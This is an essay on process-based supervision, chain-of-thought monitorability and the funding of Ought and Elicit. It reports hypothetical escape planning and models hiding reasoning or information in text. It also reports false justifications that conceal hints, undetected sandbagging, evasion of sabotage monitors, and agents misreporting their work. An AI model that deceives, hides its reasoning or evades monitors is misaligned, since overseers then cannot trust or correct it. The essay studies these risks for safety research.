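Byrnes thinks training on myopic approval may develop the abilities that make a misgeneralised aim dangerous. If a system is allowed to think privately for hours before each proposal, training rewards whatever thinking leads to better proposals. That includes pursuing subgoals, inventing strategies, recognising its own confusion and working out how an auditor will react. A system with a long-term aim of its own could use the same abilities to plan against its supervisors.

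One objection is that training would remove such an aim, because a system that gave up approval now for some later benefit would score worse. Byrnes partly accepts this, but argues that in ordinary circumstances, caring about future consequences should help the system predict what auditors will approve, so training would strengthen the aim. The aim would conflict with approval only in a situation unlike any in training, such as the system's first real chance to escape, and by then a low score would come too late. He also expects that if several aims explain past rewards equally well, the system will tend to keep the one it learned first.

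Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. A system could reason about its own goals and choose a single step that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA's training provides no incentive to do this, but a system that does well at its tasks might also be likely to think of it. They consider the concern reasonable but don't think this result is inevitable.

Neither Byrnes nor Karnofsky gives a numerical probability. Karnofsky, who worries more about rewarding unintended results, puts "significant credence" on a future in which researchers fail to train models' internal motivations directly but the danger still doesn't materialise. Byrnes thinks goal misgeneralisation is still "a massive problem" even with myopic approval. He would rather shape a system's motivations directly, and doesn't see how myopic approval makes that easier.

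Karnofsky also suggests that a system that adopts a misleading proxy for the intended goal may do less harm under process-based supervision than under outcome-based supervision. Byrnes accepts that he may be right, but would instead say that however bad process-based supervision is, outcome-based supervision is even worse. A developer could accept that comparison and still want additional protection.

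Much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about how powerful AI will learn. Byrnes mostly shares Karnofsky's optimism about a system that learns almost entirely by imitating human writing, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. Such a system would probably plan in human ways towards human ends, and people don't typically try to seize power from humanity. But he doubts that this training can produce AI powerful enough to transform society. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 already get much of their skill from trial and error, so systems trained almost entirely by imitation are less typical now than when the two men discussed them.

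The disagreement also affects which version of process-based supervision is worth funding. Someone who shares Karnofsky's estimate could be fairly content with myopic approval of large steps, which doesn't require much progress in dividing tasks. Someone who shares Byrnes's estimate has more reason to want a system decomposed into small, limited parts, provided that parts too simple to plan against anyone can still do useful work.

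## Do the written steps show how the system reached its answer?

A system's written steps, even approved ones, may not show how it reached its answer, because most of a neural network's computation does not appear in what it writes. This gives people who worry about hidden planning a reason to want systems built from small parts. The difference between the written steps and the actual computation matters most for step-level reward, which scores the written text, and for decomposed systems, whose supervisors need to know what each part is doing.

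### A plan or a hope

Byrnes objected that each printed step is the outcome of an unseen process. His example is a system that has to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The system computes for a while, prints a proposed step, carries it out and starts again. Someone who reads only the printouts sees an orderly engineering project, but the computation behind each step is still hidden, even if the sequence is called a "process".

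In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes distinguishes the plan, which is what developers do while they train and run the system, from the hope that the printouts describe everything important that is happening. Nothing in the plan guarantees that they do. The system could spend its first period of private computation working out how to escape onto the internet, then print a first step that helps it do so.

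Dividing the hidden work into shorter steps still helps. If a ten-hour project has 100 printed steps, the system has to produce something checkable about every six minutes. How much this helps depends on what carries over between steps. A system with a private memory can pursue one hidden plan for all ten hours, but one that starts each step with only text that people can read has to restart the plan each time or hide it in the text.

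Byrnes would welcome interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity means, as a way to examine the computation within each step. Developers could also limit how much computation the system does before each written output, which is roughly what Ought proposed.

### How much a small part can hide

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) proposes limiting both the computation that people can't follow and the unreadable information that a system keeps between steps. For example, the part of a system that checks whether a paragraph mentions a placebo may reach its answer in a way nobody understands, but it has little information from which to form a harmful plan and nowhere to store one between steps.

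The form of the answer matters as well as the size of the part. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information. Suppose another part writes a 100-token summary and chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. In principle, the summary could carry:

100 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 1,660 bits

Most of that capacity carries ordinary meaning, but the choice of wording can also carry information that a reader wouldn't notice. Designers can limit this by asking for yes-or-no answers, numbers or exact quotations where the task allows.

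A participant in Ought's 2022 Q&A asked why developers couldn't make an entire AI system safe by limiting its computation in the same way. A system limited like that would be too weak to be much use for a literature review. Ought is betting that many weak parts can together do work that one weak system can't. It saw this approach as complementary to interpretability, because a system with less hidden computation leaves less to decipher.

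Isolation means losing the gains from joint tuning, missing clues scattered through a long text, and paying to read the same text repeatedly. Suppose a paper has 40 paragraphs of 250 tokens each, and a reviewer has ten questions about it. One large model can read the 10,000 tokens once and answer all ten. A decomposed system that asks each question of each paragraph separately makes 400 calls. If each call includes 50 tokens of instructions, the system reads 120,000 tokens, so its model has to cost less than a twelfth as much per token to be cheaper.

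A limit on size may also stop working as models improve. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after their initial training can later do more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports the same link and finds that some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. After an upgrade, a part with the same size and job could therefore do more hidden reasoning. Developers would have to test what each part can do without writing out its reasoning, and might have to keep using weaker models while competitors upgraded.

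According to the Russian business site Инк, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. Ought's approach involves a similar tradeoff, but this result concerns single models and doesn't show that dividing the work among separate parts would be worthwhile.

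### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of Ought's answer in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote subquestions and answered them all in a single context (the text it can see at once). In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answered the subquestions in separate calls, without seeing the original question, and then combined the results.

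The researchers cut the model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the text. They also added misleading cues, such as a user's suggested answer, and measured how far these swayed the model. Factored decomposition was considerably more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. It was also less accurate, though it kept some of the accuracy that models gain by writing out their reasoning.

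Separate contexts help because a model given only "Did the study use a placebo?" can't lean towards an answer that a user suggested to a different question. But the model that writes the subquestions is still given the suggestion. If a user remarks that a trial looks badly run, the subquestions may cover only its faults. The conclusion could then be slanted even if every sub-answer is honest.

In the experiment, the researchers changed how they prompted the models but did not train them on judgements of their steps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the structure of a decomposed system than for the training method. It also used 2023 models, and the newer measurements cited here concern a single model's chain of thought.

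### What the reasoning leaves out

In April 2025, Anthropic gave two reasoning models test questions with hints about the answers. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing that they had followed the hints.

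These rates measure how often the text names a particular cause, but the text can help produce an answer without naming everything that influenced the answer. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence written steps that never mention it. If a hint favours option C, for example, the model may examine C first, find something to support it and stop. Those steps led to C, but they don't tell the reader why the model examined C first. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

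Whether the omission matters depends on what the supervisor wants to know. A supervisor checking a mathematical proof only needs to know that the steps are valid, but one checking for an improper motive needs the hint that the text left out. A chain of thought can omit a lot and still reveal a plan to cheat, so developers also measure monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

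OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. According to Exame, the UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite in one simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought.

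OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots, and said its evaluations were less effective because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The monitor may also have gotten worse because the text contained an innocent explanation for actions it should have investigated. That would be a problem for any version of process-based supervision in which the judge reads the system's own account of a step.

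Tests may also give a poor picture of ordinary use. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### From endorsed reasoning to unrewarded reasoning

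In 2023, OpenAI said process supervision benefits alignment because it trains a model to write a chain of thought that people endorse. OpenAI also expected the resulting reasoning to be easier to interpret. By 2025, researchers from several laboratories thought that training could damage readable reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring as imperfect but promising. It urged developers to invest in monitoring alongside other safety methods and to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and included Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. *CoT Monitoring* explains that rewarding a model's chain of thought (CoT) for looking good can teach the model to hide its intentions.

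OpenAI now aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It restated this policy in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, after finding that language models used to score transcripts had accidentally graded the reasoning too in some training runs. Its evidence made it less concerned about these incidents, but it still expected that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis.

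The policy is now part of a wider safety argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI has since described monitorability as a core part of these safety cases.

But the reasoning has become less informative even though it was left unrewarded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

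One test measures how often a model can, when asked, change how it writes its reasoning while solving a problem, for instance by avoiding certain words. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, 13 earlier models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. At the highest reasoning settings, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only commands to tools and no written reasoning.

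A model's ability to alter its reasoning on request is not evidence of deception. Инк notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. A model can therefore behave better even as its supervisors become less able to check that it does.

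Later models have not reversed the decline. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. In November, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase models' control over their written reasoning.

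A model's architecture may make its written steps even less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's "looped" design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

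It may still be possible to reward reasoning without making it harder to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. If *C* is the chain of thought, *Y* the output and *H* the uncertainty in bits, the information it gives is:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Suppose a model is equally likely to comply with a request or refuse it, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its response. If reading the reasoning always lets someone predict the response with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information about the response.

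This reward needs no human labels and does not train the model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after different kinds of training, and monitorability improved in all three. But reasoning can predict an answer without disclosing what caused the answer. For example, if a hint leads a model to choose option C and the model always writes the same false justification first, that justification predicts C perfectly without revealing the hint.

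### Which version does the reversal count against?

The reversal counts most directly against training a model on scores for the steps in its own chain of thought, because OpenAI now tries to avoid this. It doesn't count against using a grader only to choose among finished solutions, as in OpenAI's 2023 maths experiments, because the model that wrote the solutions never learns from the scores. Developers can also grade what a model hands in, such as a proof, without grading the chain of thought behind it.

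Myopic approval can avoid the problem in a similar way if the overseer scores only the proposal. In Karnofsky's procedure, the overseer examines the system's reasoning during an audit, so the score could reward reasoning that looks good. Instead, one person could score the proposal while another reads the reasoning for warning signs, without affecting the reward. But the scorer would then know even less about why the system made the proposal, and this lack of knowledge is already a weakness of the method in long projects.

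Written steps better show how an answer was reached in a decomposed system than in a single model, because the system's parts use the written messages to do their work. A single model's answer can draw on anything the network has computed, written or not. In a decomposed system, a summariser that sees only the passages another part has extracted cannot use a passage that was left out. Rewarding a good extract therefore rewards useful work more than a description of it. If the extracting part is itself a reasoning model, developers can judge its extracts and leave its private chain of thought ungraded.

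Reading the chains of thought inside very small parts may not help much. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A decomposed system gives its parts tasks of that kind, so people would have to understand the system from how it divides the work and from the messages between parts.

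Those messages can also carry hidden information if training rewards the model that writes them for what happens later. In the MONA experiments, the loan summaries carried hidden information in their tone, even when a frozen copy of the model read them. Keeping the parts separate therefore doesn't prevent the problem if each part's score still depends on the final result. Judging a summary only on how well it summarises removes the incentive to hide information in it.

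## Did this research need charitable money, and does it now?

Funders often call a topic neglected when few others work on it, and they call a grant additional when it pays for work that nobody else would have funded in time. A grant to a neglected topic may not be additional, for instance if a company is about to start the same work.

### What companies would pay for anyway

Step-level reward did not need charitable money. DeepMind and OpenAI published their comparisons of training on steps and training on results in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI paid for its own 800,000 or so step labels. Both companies had reasons to want models that reason correctly, and researchers can cheaply check whether a training method works on maths problems with known answers and on code that a program can test.

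Myopic approval offers less immediate profit, but Google DeepMind researchers developed and tested MONA. Follow-up research may be lacking, since the core team moved on to other work.

Decomposed systems had fewer backers. When a participant in the August 2022 session asked who else was researching factored cognition, Ought named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. It also pointed to machine-learning research that avoided end-to-end training without using the term "factored cognition". Two of the three researchers worked at companies that Ought expected to prefer outcome-based methods, though a researcher's interest is much weaker support than a company's budget.

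| Work | A company's reason to pay | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level reward for maths | Better products and quick tests of success | DeepMind, OpenAI and DeepSeek |
| Myopic approval | Mostly long-term safety | Google DeepMind |
| Decomposed systems for literature reviews | Customers want evidence they can trace | Donors until 2023, then investors |
| Decomposed systems for questions without checkable answers | Weak, because buyers can't tell whether they got a good answer | Donors, indirectly, through Ought |

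Grants might also have changed what company researchers thought. But OpenAI cited Ought, and Ought had credited Uesato, so the influence ran in both directions, and it is hard to tell how much of the companies' research the grants led to.

### From non-profit to company

In 2022 Ought was trying to collect donations from the researchers who used Elicit. It thought it might later launch commercial products, such as a service that let organisations run Elicit on their own documents. Ought described a conflict between research and product work. A useful feature may teach nothing about alignment, and the best fix for a product problem may be a bigger model. Staff expected to find it harder to make good choices about this "if we were a for-profit".

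Thirteen months later, most of them were working for Elicit, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. On 25 September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit was now a separate company and had bought Ought's intellectual property. Three board members with no conflicts of interest in the new company, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision to sell. They took advice from non-profit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, but might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

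Elicit raised $9 million at the time of the split, in a round led by the investment firm Fifty Years. It reported that more than 200,000 researchers used its product each month. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million, led by Spark Capital and Footwork, at a valuation of $100 million. By then it had more than 400,000 monthly users and planned to expand beyond academic research.

Private investors put in $31 million, more than three times the roughly $9.2 million that funders had awarded or recommended to Ought. The early grants were probably still necessary, because in 2018 Ought was running reasoning experiments with volunteers and had no product to sell to attract investors. The need for the Future Fund's $5 million grant to build Elicit is more doubtful, because private investment arrived only sixteen months later. That grant may only have brought the product forward by a year or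 two.

### What Elicit kept

In October 2023 Elicit said it used process supervision and preferred transparent systems made of "bounded components" to large black-box models. It hoped users would learn to demand such systems, other companies would learn to build them, and the labs training the underlying models would support both.

Reasoning models trained on results then improved a lot. Elicit's *Against RL* (January 2025) nevertheless called reinforcement learning at best an intermediate step towards safe, highly capable systems. It argued that the method learns little from each piece of evidence, makes reasoning harder to read and encourages reward hacking. It predicted many more successes for reinforcement learning before these problems became decisive. It suggested that a system could instead learn by deliberately revising knowledge that people can inspect, while its language models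 stay unchanged.

By 2026 Stuhlmüller was less certain about process supervision. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he joked that Ought had been "young and naive" when it decided to check the process, though he thought the original justification had largely held up. He considered it an open question how much of the solution is checking the process and how much is checking the output better.

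He described an informal test in which Elicit's staff asked several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the staff asked how many papers the agents had actually analysed, responses from models stated that they hadn't followed the instructions. Elicit sells a remedy for this failure, so the anecdote is weak evidence of how common it is.

The remedy is a small programming language. An agent uses it to write a program, for example to screen a set of papers and extract data from those that pass, and Elicit's software runs the program as written. Jungwon Byun, Elicit's other co-founder, said that document 9,999 then gets the same process as document five.

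This guarantees that the listed steps happen, but not that the model does each one well. Stuhlmüller described current models in general as trained on outcomes, and said that Elicit fine-tunes models mainly for efficiency. Elicit has therefore kept Ought's division of the task but largely given up its training method. Its product isn't a decomposed system in the sense used here, and it doesn't fit either of the other two versions of process-based supervision.

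Elicit's founders also learned that reading every step is a poor way to check a long process. Around 2021 Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer to show what language-model programs had done. Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that going through the steps in order proved slow and didn't scale. She preferred to check whether the conclusions were consistent with one another, or how much they changed when an assumption changed. Stuhlmüller would like outputs to come with "certificates" that let people check the reasoning even if nobody supervised the process that produced it. Mathematical proofs already do this, but he thought the idea was very underdeveloped in less formal fields.

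### If safety pays, why give grants?

In February 2024 Elicit argued that some safer methods are "alignment windfalls", the opposite of alignment taxes. An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align powerful AI and to raise its profits over the next three to twelve months.

Companies can have a commercial reason to fund alignment work when it improves their products. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, estimated that training on people's ratings of its answers accounted for 5–20% of the total cost of an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, but this training also made the model more useful to customers. Factored cognition could also be worth funding for products whose users need reliable reasoning. Elicit, for example, can charge researchers for answers they can trace, because they stake their reputations on what they publish.

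The argument assumes that start-ups are very good at finding profit and quick to drop anything that costs them money. If so, safety advocates can change what is profitable, for example through regulation, or show companies profitable methods they hadn't noticed. Start-ups tend to look only a month or two ahead, and one that finds a very profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. Somebody therefore has to find and publicise these methods, and other companies will then copy them out of self-interest.

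The difficulty for a donor is that a method which pays within a year might attract private money anyway. A grant is still worthwhile if finding the method is the expensive part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research costs $5 million and has a one in ten chance of success. If the company that succeeded could earn $20 million before its rivals caught up, its expected return would be:

0.1 × $20 million = $2 million

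No company would spend $5 million for that, although many might profit from the method once somebody else found and published it. If a company could earn $100 million instead, the expected return would be $10 million, and a grant might replace private investment.

This is a stronger argument for funding early, uncertain research that anyone can use than for funding product development. Under the twelve-month limit, a method that would become profitable in five years still counts as a tax, so a grant might speed up a method that would eventually have been developed without it.

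The market can also spread a method without its safety benefit. Elicit's customers have good reason to care that all 10,000 papers went through the same process, but much less reason to care how the models that read them were trained. Stuhlmüller thought the large model companies were moving slightly in Elicit's direction, and mentioned an Anthropic feature for running workflows, though he hadn't followed it closely. If he is right, the market is spreading structured workflows, but not the separately trained parts that Ought's safety argument depended on.

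Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an extract from an April investor update, says that a company needs to start with problems that have good revenue potential, and that organisations prefer to buy things with "clean measurable payoffs". Elicit chose health economics, which estimates whether drugs are worth their cost. By April 2026, it had agreements with about 30% of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies.

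The choice has some merit as a test of Ought's idea, because nobody can easily check whether an estimate of a drug's value is right. But Elicit acknowledges that much of the work is persuading authorities that a drug is worthwhile. The work also relies on clinical data, and the hardest decisions about policy and AI alignment have no such data. Elicit hopes to expand into policy and government, and expects this to take a lot of money. Until it does, the market is least likely to fund the work Ought used to justify its research.

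### Could better reasoning make AI more dangerous?

A participant opened the 2022 session by asking why Ought's project "won't kill us all", since many people fear a system that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems. Ought answered that AI systems will probably become capable of sophisticated planning anyway, and that the danger is that people won't know how to direct those abilities towards good thinking about such problems.

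Ought added that Ajeya Cotra's argument about AI takeover depends on end-to-end training on a feedback signal. That signal can't distinguish a system with good intentions from one that fakes them during training. Ought hoped decomposition would reduce the need for end-to-end training. It didn't rely on the easier answer that Elicit only gives advice, because for very capable AI "there isn't much of a distinction between giving advice and taking actions".

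The participant also worried about misuse. Ought thought that a tool made for good reasoning would be less useful for persuasion or military robotics than a tool made for those purposes, and that Ought could monitor and restrict usage. The participant replied that high-quality reasoning is about as general a purpose as a tool can have. This objection seems strong, because someone designing a weapon also needs to search the literature and compare plans.

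Ought's main reply has become weaker since 2022, because Elicit now gets much of its ability from large models that other companies trained. But that also means Elicit's direct contribution to those models' abilities is probably small.

Helping safety and capability research equally may not be enough, either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety research needs 12 more years and dangerous AI is 10 years away. A tool that makes both kinds of research 25% faster cuts these to 9.6 and 8 years, so safety research still finishes 1.6 years too late. If the tool speeds up capability research by only 4%, dangerous AI also arrives after about 9.6 years, and safety research finishes just in time. This example assumes that the tool can speed up all progress, although AI development also depends on chips and data centres. But if safety research starts behind, Ought's earlier reply, that a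 tool useful for capabilities should be very useful for safety too, doesn't show that safety research would finish in time.

Elicit now tries to make hard-to-verify tasks easy to verify, using decomposition, process supervision and other techniques. Developers can already train models very effectively on tasks that are easy to check. If Elicit or anyone else finds a good way to check forecasts or strategic advice, an AI laboratory could use that check as a reward. This would extend outcome-based training into the areas where Ought wanted an alternative to it.

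Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that a check on a finished model can be imperfect, but one used as a training reward must withstand a model that optimises hard against it. Elicit is working on the easier problem of checking finished models. A laboratory could still try to train a model against a published check, and might produce one that has learned to fool it. The windfall argument favours publishing such methods so that others copy them, but the capability objection is a reason to be careful about what to publish.

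### Where the money goes now

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the fund launched on 30 July 2025, and first-round applications were due by 10 September. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund began with more than £15 million and had grown to £27 million by the time it made its first 60 grants. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced in February that two of its researchers were among the recipients.

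Only part of the money comes from philanthropic groups. Governments, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million. AI companies are therefore willing to pay for some alignment research outside their own laboratories, though this doesn't show that they would pay for work on decomposition.

More than 800 applicants competed for the 60 grants, so at most 7.5% succeeded. The grants averaged £450,000, from a total of £27 million, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives their range as £50,000 to £1 million. Ought was spending about $1 million a year in 2019, so even the largest of these grants would not have supported it for long.

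UK AISI says the fund is needed because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* asks for projects that either stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or design systems that don't attempt them. Process-based supervision fits mainly under the second aim. In statements published by UK AISI, two of the fund's expert advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, particularly favour methods with provable guarantees. Debate protocols with mathematical proofs fit that preference better than Ought's practice of building a system and repairing it step by step.

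The fund explicitly invites work close to factored cognition. UK AISI says many of its alignment research questions concern debate and scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors). It says this mostly reflects what its own teams and collaborators have worked on, and warns applicants not to read it as a ranking of importance.

UK AISI described three of the 60 projects in its announcement, and LawZero's is the closest to a decomposed system. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This design doesn't establish that LawZero will train the components on judgements of their steps, or that the components will be small.

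The second project uses economics to study how rules and incentives can keep AI systems safe, including what they should remember or forget. The third tries to make the results of training more predictable. Neither is described as research on decomposition, debate or step supervision. UK AISI chose the three to illustrate the range of its grants, so the share of such research among the other 57 may not be one in three.

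Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, remained a major funder after it stopped funding Ought. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. By comparison, its three grants to Ought totaled about $3.1 million over less than two years. The $12 million covers many kinds of research, so it doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy was still spending on decomposition or step supervision.

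The AI Safety Fund has mostly sought proposals on subjects other than factored cognition. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluating AI agents, and synthetic content. One project builds monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users or developers. Another project, on scalable oversight of networks of agents, might draw on some of the same ideas as factored cognition.

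UK AISI planned to open another round of the Alignment Project in summer 2026. It later closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who want to compare a decomposed system with an end-to-end one, using the same data and computing budget, may therefore have to look elsewhere for funding.

Elicit has the relevant experience but little commercial reason to run that comparison. In July 2026 Elicit reported that its search tool found more of the papers that biomedical experts rely on than five other search systems did. Customers can use that result to choose a product, but it doesn't show whether supervising the steps made the product better.
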